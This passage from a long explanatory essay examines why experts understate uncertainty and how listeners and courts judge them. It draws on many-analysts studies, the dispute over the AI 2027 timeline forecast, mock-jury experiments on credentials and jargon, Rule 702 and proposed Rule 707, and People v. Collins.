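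The 59% shows that neglect was common even when it saved almost no effort. Some people may also dislike giving an estimate like 52, which is wrong under both formulas, although the payment rule rewarded it. Complexity therefore strengthened an existing habit. It had the same effect in two versions where people made investment bids, and in one without any hint, where neither formula deserved more weight.

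When Musolff and Zimmermann asked directly how likely the favoured formula was to be correct, the two groups gave similar answers, about 68% in the easier version and 71% in the harder one. Both are close to the true 65%, so people who had just acted as if the formula were certain could still say, accurately, that it was not. In a separate pilot study, answers in the two versions were also similar when the question was put off until the next day.

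Participants were also more confident in the harder version, even though their answers were worse. They gave a higher probability that their answers were, on average, within 10 points of the best possible ones, and they bet more of their bonus money on it. Musolff and Zimmermann suggest that people judge an answer within the simplified picture they used to reach it. Someone who correctly calculated 65 from one formula would then be confident in that answer because the calculation was right.

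An expert who has spent months on one model is in a similar position, with far more calculation to feel sure about. The expert may readily agree in conversation that the model could be wrong, but still report an interval that assumes it is right. The experiment involved arithmetic that took less than a minute, so it can only suggest that experts behave this way.

Complexity does not make everyone more confident, however. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) gave 1,036 US residents professional inflation forecasts that differed in complexity, and people changed their own expectations less after the more complex ones. They may have found someone else's complex forecast hard to interpret, whereas Musolff and Zimmermann's participants had done the work themselves and could avoid the difficulty by dropping one of the models. Difficulty may therefore make analysts more confident even when it makes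 their audience hesitate.

### More facts about the same case

More information can make people much more confident without making them much more accurate. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, the life story of a young man in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes and said how confident they were. Between the first and last instalments, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have scored 20%.

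In 2008 Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie reported three studies in which people predicted the results of American football games from growing amounts of information. The participants' confidence increased more than their accuracy, so the pattern is not limited to the one case history, which a single researcher chose and which may have been unusually hard to learn from.

More data should make people surer, but the readers' confidence rose more than the data justified. Perhaps they formed a picture of the young man early on and used each new instalment to fill it in, without testing it against another. Tsai and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people fail to allow for their limited ability to use the extra facts. Under either explanation, the length of an expert's report is a poor guide to its accuracy, and a long report may inflate its writer's confidence more than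 anyone else's.

### Many teams, one set of data

We can rarely see what an expert would have concluded from other reasonable assumptions, but giving many experts the same data is one way to find out.

In a project published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates ranged from odds 11% lower for dark-skinned players to odds nearly three times as high, with a median of 31% higher. Twenty of the teams found a statistically reliable difference. Each team made defensible choices about which other facts to adjust for and which statistical method to use.

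In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported a larger project in which 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the teams' 1,253 statistical models showed a reliable reduction, 17% showed a reliable increase, and the rest showed no clear effect. The organisers coded each team's choices, but these explained very little of the variation in results.

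Albert Menkveld and colleagues asked 164 teams to test the same hypotheses about financial markets, and published the results in 2024. The answers again varied substantially, and the teams underestimated how much they would vary. The underestimate is the more important finding here because it concerns the experts' awareness of across-model uncertainty, not just its size.

A standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in such studies, describes how much an estimate would change if the researchers drew a new sample and analysed it in the same way. It does not describe how much the estimate would change if a different team analysed the same sample. A reader who had seen only one of the 29 football papers would not have known that the other 28 existed.

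Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl objected in 2021 that the teams analysing the football data disagreed largely because the question was unclear. One team might compare all dark-skinned players with all light-skinned players. Another might compare only players in the same position, because defenders commit more fouls than strikers. A third might try to isolate a referee's prejudice about a given foul. The true answers to these questions could differ, so different estimates do not mean that anyone analysed the data badly.

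This is a good objection to treating the spread of results as a measure of error, but it is less helpful to someone who has to use one of the results. A football association that reads a single estimate with a narrow interval still needs to know that another reasonable reading of the question would have produced a different number. The interval is calculated as if its assumptions were correct, including the choice of question. Asking a more precise question should reduce the spread and would also tell the reader what the number means.

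### Do later studies land where earlier ones say they should?

Economists cannot check a standard error against the truth, as forecasters eventually can, because nobody ever observes the true effect of a policy. In *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, Schorfheide and You (2025) instead used the estimates and standard errors from some studies to predict the estimate in another study of the same effect. They then counted how often that estimate fell inside a range that should have contained it 80% of the time.

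| Studies | How often the 80% range was right |
|---|---|
| Psychology experiments repeated at 36 sites | 64–71% |
| Trials of expanded access to small loans | 73% |
| US government trials of "nudges", such as reminder letters | 38–42% |

The result for small loans is weak evidence because, with only 15 groups of studies, a shortfall of that size could easily be chance. The other two results are clearer. In the psychology experiments, the shortfall was larger when Schorfheide and You dropped the effects that had not replicated well.

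These figures assume that the studies in each group estimate exactly the same quantity, so the objection to the football project applies here too. Schorfheide and You accounted for it by letting the true effect vary from study to study and asking how much it would have to vary for the ranges to be right.

Suppose two studies each report a standard error of 5. If the true effect is the same in both, the difference between their estimates has a standard deviation of 7.1, and an 80% range for the second estimate extends 9.1 on either side of the first. If the true effects vary between places, with a standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation of the difference becomes 10. The same range contains the second estimate only about 64% of the time, even though both teams calculated their standard errors correctly.

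Allowing for such variation brought the psychology ranges to 80% or slightly above. For the nudges, the estimated variation between studies was typically about 15 times the reported standard error. The resulting ranges were too wide, partly because it is hard to say which trials belong together. A letter about vaccination and a letter about parking fines may have similar wording but quite different effects.

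Schorfheide and You accept that the data cannot show whether the standard errors were too small or the true effects differed. The distinction matters for deciding whether an expert made a mistake, but it matters less to a city that wants to know whether a letter that worked elsewhere will work there. The reported interval is too narrow for the city's purpose under either explanation, and Schorfheide and You suggest widening it by a "factor of safety".

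Their three tests are weak evidence about complicated models, because they deliberately chose randomised trials, which need few assumptions. Their opening example is more relevant. It concerns estimates, from large mathematical models of an economy, of how strongly inflation responds to firms' costs. One such model's 90% region for its two key numbers was far smaller than the spread of estimates from other published models. Schorfheide and You list several innocent reasons for the spread, such as different countries and periods, but several other reasons on their list are differences in what the modellers assumed.

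### The AI 2027 forecast

A public dispute in 2025 between a critic and a group of forecasters shows all of this happening to one forecast, *AI 2027*. The scenario describes month by month how AI could become superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with detailed research appendices and computer code.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group had to trade off vague statements, which are more likely to be true, against detailed ones, which are more useful to think through. When the writing began, the scenario's timing was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. By publication, no one in the group had 2027 as their median.

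The supporting forecast estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One method extended a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. The forecast started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.

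The forecasters gave over 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, one of them the type used in the forecast. Each had three adjustable numbers, and the difference in fit was negligible, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months of human work. The alternative curve was much simpler than the forecast's full calculation, which had about nine adjustable numbers by titotal's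 count. But it was no simpler than the fitted version of the forecast's own curve, so penalising extra parameters could not favour either one.

The critique then draws six curves that arguably fit the data, if one accepts plausible reasons for ignoring some of the points. The table shows when five of them reach the level of a superhuman coder. Each curve has two dates because the forecasters disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need.

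| Curve | If 1.5 months is enough | If it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast's accelerating curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster trend of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| The critic's alternative | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

The critic endorsed none of them. The choice of curve moves the date by years, while the data barely distinguish the curves.

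The forecasters accounted for some uncertainty by running the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and dividing their weight among several types of curve. But the original version used fixed values for the starting horizon and the 10% acceleration. The curve they called exponential also accelerated, because every version assumed that AI would speed up AI research. Much of the variation therefore stayed within one view of how progress works.

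Some of the detail also mattered less to the forecast than readers might have thought. The write-up of the group's preferred method described fitting a curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves. Lifland told the critic that the fitted curve had informed those estimates. The critic first called the omission a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table did list the estimates, but still thought the write-up gave the wrong impression.

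In December 2025 the forecasters published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that many curves fit the past data and had already paid the critic $500 for finding errors. The median date in the time-horizon method, with Lifland's inputs, moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after correcting the problems that this critic and another, Peter Johnson, had raised. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

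They defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. If an AI system eventually outperforms humans at tasks of every length, its horizon on METR's human-based measure is infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so the trend must accelerate at some point. This argument is stronger than any based on the 11 data points, but it is more useful for predicting where the curve ends than when the acceleration begins. Lifland guessed that the acceleration would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and they acknowledged in the reply that the curve is probably too aggressive at shorter horizons.

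The two sides also disagreed about what such a forecast is for. The critic objected to people basing life decisions on a model with little empirical support, and recommended plans that would still work if their expectations were badly wrong. The forecasters replied that people cannot avoid guessing, since someone who decides to go to law school is already betting that AI will not soon make the degree worthless. They argued that an explicit model, even a flawed one, is better than intuition alone. Both sides can be right, because a model can be the best available and still deserve much less confidence than its output suggests.

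The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, for a slightly different milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It attributes the change partly to a new version of METR's measure, results from newer AI models and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly again and reported somewhat more confidence, because the modelling and the evidence had improved.

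In about a year, the group's central dates moved more than two years later and then more than a year earlier. The move to later dates is more instructive for readers of expert forecasts, because it came mainly from correcting the calculation and not from new evidence about AI.

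## What makes jurors believe an expert?

Overconfident experts would do less harm if listeners allowed for their overconfidence. Trials are a good place to see whether listeners do, because jurors have to judge testimony from fields they have never studied. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 civil trials. Experts testified in 86% of them, with an average of nearly four experts per trial. In many of the trials, the two sides called opposing experts from the same general field.

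Most of the evidence comes from mock trials, in which volunteers read or watch a case and give a verdict. Researchers can change one thing about the expert, keep everything else the same and see whether the verdicts change.

### Two routes to persuasion

Much of this research rests on two similar theories from the early 1980s, which Valez, Neal and Kovera (2016) summarise in *Juries, Witnesses, and Persuasion*. In both, a message can persuade by two routes. On the central route, listeners weigh what the speaker says, so strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues outside the argument, such as the speaker's credentials or charm, or the number of points made. People take the central route only if they can follow the message and care enough to try.

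Cooper and colleagues describe an experiment that varied how much listeners cared about the issue. People heard a case for requiring final-year students to take a comprehensive exam, supposedly written by either a national commission on higher education or a high-school class. People the exam would not affect were swayed by the source, while those it would affect were swayed by the quality of the arguments. Jurors presumably do care, so Cooper and colleagues expected them to rely on cues such as the source mainly when they could not follow the testimony.

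Cues such as credentials can help jurors judge whether an expert is likely to be right, and Goldman lists credentials among the evidence a novice can use. A friendly manner is almost no help. People don't always judge well when they weigh the content either, since Valez and colleagues report that jurors often miss flaws in the methods behind an expert's research.

### Credentials in the PCB trial

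Cooper and colleagues showed 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, an hour-long video of a civil trial. A worker claimed that polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. Both sides agreed that he had been exposed, so the only question was whether the PCBs had caused his cancer. A biochemist testified for the worker and an epidemiologist for the company.

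The biochemist had either strong credentials (degrees from prestigious universities, 45 articles and a journal editorship) or weaker ones (degrees from obscure colleges, fewer articles and a job at a large state university). He also testified either in plain language, saying that PCBs caused "liver disease" in animals, or in technical language, saying that they caused "hepatomegaly" and "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. The company's expert always had strong credentials and spoke technically.

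| Biochemist's language | Biochemist's credentials | Jurors who sided with the worker | Average probability that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | Weaker | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Weaker | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials helped the worker's case a great deal when the biochemist spoke technically but made no reliable difference when he spoke plainly, as the two-route theory predicts.

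The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Each group had only 12 to 16 jurors, so the 91% and 64% in the first two rows are about 11 out of 12 and 10 out of 16. Cooper and colleagues report that a gap this large would arise only 0.1% of the time if credentials made no difference. The same test on those counts gives 9%, or 18% if equally large gaps in the other direction are included. The jurors' probability estimates support the theory better because they differ much more between groups.

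The rise from 49% to 96% among jurors multiplies the odds by about 24. Credentials deserve some weight, but it is hard to believe that a famous university makes an expert's testimony 24 times stronger as evidence. The exact figure is very rough because there were so few people.

Two other results fit the theory less well. Jurors in every group scored about 7 out of 10 on a test of the facts, although those who heard technical language should have remembered less if it stopped them from following the argument. The test may have been too easy to show a difference. The well-credentialed biochemist also did much better when he spoke technically than when he spoke plainly (96% against 53%), so the language seems to have impressed people. Cooper and colleagues suggest that jurors may have expected a distinguished scientist to sound like one and been disappointed when he did not.

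Joel Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus used the same case in 2000 to test another cue, the expert's fee. According to Valez and colleagues, jurors who heard technical testimony found a highly paid expert less persuasive than a lower-paid one, while jurors who heard plain testimony ignored the fee. The University of Derby's *6.3 Expert testimony video transcript*, a lecture on this research, calls this the hired-gun effect. Difficult testimony therefore does not always make jurors more trusting.

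### When the language is itself a cue

*It's Not What She Says, It's How She Says It* (2012) tested whether jurors expect men to use complex language and women to use simple language, and whether experts persuade more when their language matches that expectation. It also varied cognitive load, the demands that leave a person less attention for the testimony. The results gave the idea some support, mainly for female experts. A University of Derby lecturer who worked on the study reports that men were more persuasive than women when the experts used complex language and the listeners were under load.

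As in the PCB experiment, who the expert was mattered more when listeners struggled. But the two experiments give language different roles. In Cooper and colleagues' account, plain words help jurors judge the content, so they rely less on cues such as credentials. In the later study, plain words are also a cue, because jurors compare them with what they expect from the speaker. The accounts make different predictions about a woman with excellent credentials who testifies in technical terms. If Cooper and colleagues are right, her credentials should help her most in that case, but the later study suggests that her language would count against her. The PCB experiment can't settle this because its expert was a man.

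Their unexpected result helps reconcile the accounts. A distinguished man who spoke plainly and a woman who spoke technically may both have lost support because neither sounded as jurors expected.

But the evidence on gender is inconsistent. In a 2005 experiment that the Derby lecturer describes, a man testifying about price fixing was more persuasive when the companies crushed rock, and a woman giving the same testimony was more persuasive when they supplied perfume. This effect was largest when the testimony was complex. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) cites another study in which complexity made female experts more influential, but its own two experiments on gender found no effect on verdicts.

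The effect of technical language also varies. Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues (2001), in *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence*, gave 120 mock jurors versions of a civil trial and found that verdicts favoured the plaintiffs when the evidence was clear and the experts presented it in technical language. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) reports experiments by Lombrozo and a doctoral student in which technical terms made explanations harder to understand but could also make poor ones seem better than they were by hiding circular reasoning.

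Jargon may hurt the defendant as well as the expert. *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?* (Braccia, 2026) describes an experiment by Olivia Bullock in which more than 1,000 people read expert testimony about a financial fraud. Those who read a version with jargon found it harder to process, voted guilty more often and felt less confident in their verdicts than those who read a plain version. Bullock attributes the guilty votes to people blaming the defendant for the discomfort the jargon caused. A simpler reason may be that the jargon version used "fraudulent conveyances" where the plain one used "debt transfers", which leaves out the fraud.

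### Being satisfied with an explanation

Jurors who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct can still tell whether they find it satisfying. Gittings and colleagues tested how much this matters in three experiments with 1,853 people in total. Participants read summaries of a murder trial, based on a real case, in which a highway patrol officer was accused of killing a student. An expert testified that touch DNA (traces of skin cells left by handling something) on the victim's car door matched the officer. The expert had either a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, and in the first two experiments had either handled the evidence or only supervised the laboratory.

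Participants thought experts with doctorates had more expertise, but the degree had no reliable effect on verdicts. Handling the evidence made guilty verdicts more likely in the first experiment but not in the second. In all three experiments, people who found the explanation more satisfying were more likely to vote guilty. Each extra point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by between 1.44 and 1.88. One extra point would raise a juror's chance of voting guilty from 50% to between 59% and 65%.

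This does not prove that satisfaction changed anyone's vote, because participants gave their verdicts before they rated the explanation. Someone who has just voted to convict has a reason to think well of the evidence of guilt.

The third experiment addressed this by changing the explanation. Some participants read testimony with the same content but with hesitations, less confidence and frequent use of "like". They thought the expert had less expertise, but their verdicts did not reliably change. Gittings and colleagues did find an indirect effect: a better explanation raised perceived expertise, which was associated with guilty votes, although this link between perceived expertise and verdicts is only a correlation.

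The lack of a direct effect is not strong evidence against satisfaction influencing verdicts, because satisfaction with the two versions differed by only 0.39 points (6.06 against 5.67). Even if satisfaction influenced verdicts as strongly as the correlation implies, that difference would raise a 50% chance of a guilty vote to about 53.5%. An experiment with 738 people cannot reliably detect a change that small.

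The results are also compatible with the PCB trial, in which Cooper and colleagues found that credentials mattered little when testimony was easy to follow. Participants rated the DNA explanation about 6 out of 7, so most probably felt able to follow it.

Satisfaction with an explanation may depend mostly on style, but jurors also need to see how the explanation applies to the case. Valez and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment about a child sexual abuse trial in which an expert testified that real victims often seem emotional and uncertain. Jurors who heard only this summary still found a calm child more credible, even when the expert repeated the summary. They used the research only when the expert linked it to the facts of the case. Repetition makes trivia statements seem truer, but it did not help jurors who could not see what followed from the testimony.

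### Borrowed understanding

People can also feel that they understand something because someone else does. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented discoveries, such as glowing rocks. Those who read that scientists could explain the phenomenon rated their own understanding higher, although nobody had explained it to them. This "community of knowledge" effect, as Sloman and Rabb call it, disappeared when participants learned that they could not access the explanation, which suggests that people count knowledge as partly theirs if they could get access to it.

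Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, repeated the experiment with 291 people, using humming stalactites and rocks that melt in water, and found the same effect. In their second experiment, 396 people read about a court hearing in which a psychologist had assessed a defendant's state of mind with "Cognitive Intent Imaging", a technique Jones and Haga made up. Some read that the psychologist understood the science behind it, and others read that the psychologist did not.

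| Participants' ratings | Psychologist understands the technique | Psychologist does not |
|---|---|---|
| Own understanding of the technique (1–5) | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| Weight given to the testimony (0–100) | 47 | 32 |
| Weight given to the technique (0–100) | 40 | 23 |

The difference in weight may be reasonable, because jurors should give less weight to an expert who does not understand the method used. Their higher rating of their own understanding is harder to justify, because neither group had received an explanation. That rating was still low, so most people did not believe they understood the technique well.

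Whether the psychologist had one year of experience or more than fifteen made no reliable difference. Jones and Haga also found that participants felt more similar in attitude to a psychologist who understood the technique, and this feeling statistically accounted for part of the effect. They take this as support for the idea that people borrow understanding from members of their own community. But people may just prefer to see themselves as similar to someone who seems competent.

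Hardwig's argument that it is often rational to defer to experts assumes that laypeople know they are deferring. A layperson who mistakes the expert's understanding for their own may not realize this and, like the readers of easy articles, may see less need for a second opinion.

### Track record, impartiality and charm

When researchers give jurors useful information about an expert's quality, jurors use it. Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, describe eight things that bear on the quality of an expert's opinion:

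- the reliability of the field
- the expert's training in the field
- the expert's training in the particular task
- the expert's own track record
- the clarity of the opinion and whether it admits its limits
- the evidence behind the opinion
- agreement from other experts
- the expert's honesty and impartiality

In an earlier study by Martire and colleagues, people read eight statements covering these points about an expert who identifies suspects by the way they walk. High-quality evidence persuaded them more than low-quality evidence. Track record, impartiality and the agreement of other experts, all on Goldman's list, were particularly influential. Levy objected that novices cannot judge such things well for themselves. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers supplied the facts, but it suggests that people would use them if they came out at trial.

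Younan and Martire then tested whether an expert's likeability could persuade people as much as the quality of the evidence. Across two studies, 456 people read or watched a psychologist testify that a convicted murderer would probably be violent again. In the first study's high-quality testimony, the psychologist had interviewed the man for 15 hours, had a tested accuracy of 90–94% and admitted that such assessments are imperfect. In the low-quality testimony, the psychologist had interviewed him for 30 minutes, had no tested record and expressed no doubt. The psychologist was also either friendly and modest or arrogant and argumentative.

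Participants found higher-quality evidence more persuasive. They found an unpleasant psychologist less persuasive than a neutral or pleasant one, whatever the quality of the evidence. But the psychologist's likeability did not affect whether they chose death or life in prison. Their choices depended on how valid they thought the field was, how trustworthy the expert seemed, and how clear and cautious the opinion was.

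Earlier experiments probably overstated the importance of likeability. Younan and Martire point out that the likeable experts in those experiments also admitted more uncertainty, which is a sign of good evidence. Participants also learned little else about the expert, so they had few other things to base their judgments on.

### Two experts who disagree

Valez and colleagues report that when opposing experts disagree, jurors often take this as a sign that both are biased and believe neither. Jurors can then reject good evidence, since one of the experts may be right. In one study, jurors weighed the evidence better when an expert used a visual aid to show, step by step, what was wrong with the other side's research.

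Jurors may also side with the expert who supports what they already think. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, describes a classic experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and the two groups ended up further apart. Scientific literacy may not prevent this, since in a study about climate change, the more scientifically literate participants were more biased. These people were weighing the content, so the central route can lead to a biased verdict too.

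The case most relevant to the factory manager is one in which the simpler explanation comes from the less qualified expert. Harsch and Kendeou (2025), in *The contributions of explanation simplicity and source expertise*, ran three experiments that gave readers pairs of conflicting scientific explanations and varied how simple each one was, how expert its source was and how noticeable these features were. They also measured readers' prior knowledge and trust in science. Their conference abstract describes the design but gives no results. The two-route theory would predict that expertise counts for more when neither explanation is easy to follow. But people in Lombrozo's experiments preferred a single cause without an expert endorsing it, so a simple explanation might persuade even when its source is weak.

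### How sure the expert sounds

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, and BBC Science Focus' *Why you're hardwired to trust confident voices. Even when they're wrong* describes its use when people who know different things must decide together. The heuristic makes sense if speakers are well calibrated, because those who know more can justifiably be surer. It fails when speakers are too sure of their conclusions, and then it favors the experts who leave out the most uncertainty.

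But more confidence does not always help. Valez and colleagues describe an experiment in which an expert gave the same testimony with low, medium or high confidence. Jurors believed the unconfident expert least and the moderately confident one most. The researchers thought the very confident expert might have seemed arrogant.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers, who tend to question their first impressions, rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the outcome was very certain. Reflective people therefore seem to consider how predictable an outcome is when they judge an adviser's confidence. For example, they may think that an adviser who is 95% sure who will win a close election doesn't understand how elections work.

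How experts express doubt also affects how competent they seem. In a poster, Lohre (2020) compared internal uncertainty, such as "I don't know enough to choose", with external uncertainty, such as "the market is hard to predict". Admitting internal uncertainty lowered people's opinion of the speaker's competence much more than admitting external uncertainty did, although participants said they preferred leaders who were honest about both kinds.

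This gives experts a motive to leave out across-model uncertainty, an omission that makes their intervals too narrow. An engineer who says "I don't know which of these two models is right" is admitting a gap in the engineer's own knowledge, and will probably seem less competent for it. Saying that output varies from month to month is likely to be less embarrassing, because it describes the factory.

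### Numbers about a match

A mock trial described by the Derby lecturer suggests that technical evidence does not generally overwhelm jurors. In it, 480 people called for jury service watched a 70-minute film and deliberated in groups of eight. The evidence included DNA that would match only one white man in 5,072. Jurors did not give this statistic too much weight and were, if anything, too cautious about how likely it was that the sample came from the defendant.

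The wording of a statistic can also change its effect. Jonathan Koehler found in 2001 that people thought a DNA match more convincing when told that the suspect had a 0.1% chance of matching by coincidence than when told that one in 1,000 people in the city would match. The figures are the same, but the second wording makes people think of the others who would match, about 1,000 in a city of a million. Like the absent causes in the clock and machine experiments, these other possible sources had more influence once people could picture them.

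### What mock trials leave out

Some of these experiments describe the expert in only a few paragraphs, which leaves out most of what a juror would learn about an expert. Younan and Martire argue that participants may then rely on cues such as likeability instead. The PCB video lasted an hour but had no cross-examination. Gittings and colleagues included summaries from eleven witnesses and a cross-examination, but participants read them and never heard the expert speak.

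The volunteers may differ from real jurors too. Cooper and colleagues tested 40 women and 14 men, some recruited from a retirement community. Much of the later research used online workers, and the participants in Gittings and colleagues' experiments were about 35 on average. Their second experiment excluded 152 people, 19% of those tested, for failing checks that they had read carefully. This is good practice, but it leaves a more attentive group than a jury several days into a trial.

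Evidence from real trials is more reassuring. Hans reports that in a classic study, judges who recorded the verdict they would have given agreed with the jury 78% of the time, in both criminal and civil cases. Judges and juries disagreed mostly when the evidence was ambiguous. Other studies of real trials find that the strength of the evidence affects verdicts more than anything else.

These figures do not show that juries judge experts well. If judges and juries each convicted in 75% of cases, they would agree 62.5% of the time even if their decisions were unrelated. Judges also rely on many of the same mental shortcuts, and few have scientific training. Strong evidence can decide most trials while cues still sway jurors in close ones, where two credible experts are likely to disagree. Interviewing jurors afterwards does not solve the problem, because people are often unaware of what influenced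 them.

Most mock jurors also decide alone. *Science in the Jury Box*, a study of DNA evidence by Hans and others, found that jurors understood the evidence better after deliberating. But better understanding may not make jurors rely less on cues such as credentials. Cooper and colleagues thought that discussion might make jurors realise how much they had relied on an expert's credentials, but that jurors who disagreed about the testimony might also use those credentials to settle the argument.

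## How do courts screen expert models?

Volunteers in a mock trial hear whatever expert testimony the researchers have written. In a real American trial, a judge first decides whether the jury may hear the expert. If judges screened experts perfectly, it would matter less that jurors often miss flaws in an expert's methods, because the worst models would never reach them.

### What an American judge must decide

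For much of the twentieth century, American judges asked whether an expert's technique had gained general acceptance in its field, a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. The Court held that the trial judge must assess whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and applies to the facts of the case. It suggested some questions to ask:

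- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, for example before publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate, and do any standards control its use?
- Do experts in the field generally accept it?

Judges can give these questions different weights or ask others. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the duty to engineers and other experts who are not scientists. Some states, including New York, still use the older test.

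The governing text is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the rule-makers last amended in December 2023. The law professor Daniel Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, describes the six years of work behind the change, in which he took part as the drafting committee's reporter. The side that calls an expert must now show the judge that, more likely than not:

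- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data
- the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The "more likely than not" standard already applied before 2023, but the rule did not state it explicitly. Many judges had treated insufficient data or a misapplied method as a question of weight, meaning the jury should hear the testimony and decide how much to discount it. The committee's official note calls those rulings incorrect.

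The last requirement used to concern whether the expert had applied the methods reliably. It now concerns the opinion itself, so that judges will exclude conclusions that go further than the method allows. Capra had drafted a more direct clause barring experts from overstating their conclusions, but the committee settled for the subtler wording because some members feared constant arguments over words like "definitely" and the Department of Justice opposed the clause.

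Suppose the factory sues the maker of its press and calls the expert who blames the bearing. The maintenance records would count as data, and the judge could ask how often vibration readings give false alarms. The two idle times would count against the expert. Claiming to be 95% sure when the evidence supports 71% should too, but the judge would have to do the calculation to notice this.

### The English approach

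English judges have traditionally applied a less demanding test, under which an expert could testify if the jury needed help with something outside ordinary experience and the witness had the right qualifications. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a statutory reliability test for criminal trials. The government chose not to legislate, but a 2014 practice direction listed factors for judges to consider, including the quality of the data, how well the expert explains whether any inference is safe, and whether the opinion allows for the margin of uncertainty.

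Juries are rare in English civil cases, so the judge who screens the expert usually decides the case as well. That judge can limit expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires and direct both sides to share one expert.

In both countries, screening depends heavily on lawyers. According to the American committee's note, a judge need not rule on reliability if nobody objects.

### Machine output with no expert

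Rule 702 covers experts who rely on software, but a party may offer the software's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707, as quoted by Law360, would require that output to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same evidence would have to meet them when given by a witness. The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025 and decided in May 2026 not to advance it. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026, and the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version is more than three years away at the earliest. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that the existing rules mostly work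 but leave a gap for non-expert witnesses. For example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

### One in 12 million

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blond hair running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fitted the description. Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm, so the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor from a state college to testify.

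The instructor explained that the probabilities of independent events can be multiplied. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself. *People v. Collins*, CHISE's online encyclopedia entry, lists them as follows.

| Characteristic | Probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
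| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called the figures conservative and put the real chance at about one in a billion. The defence objected, but the trial judge let the jury hear the calculation as an illustration, and the jury convicted both defendants.

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm's conviction (Janet had not appealed). The court found no evidence for any of the six probabilities. The instructor had admitted he could not say how common yellow cars were.

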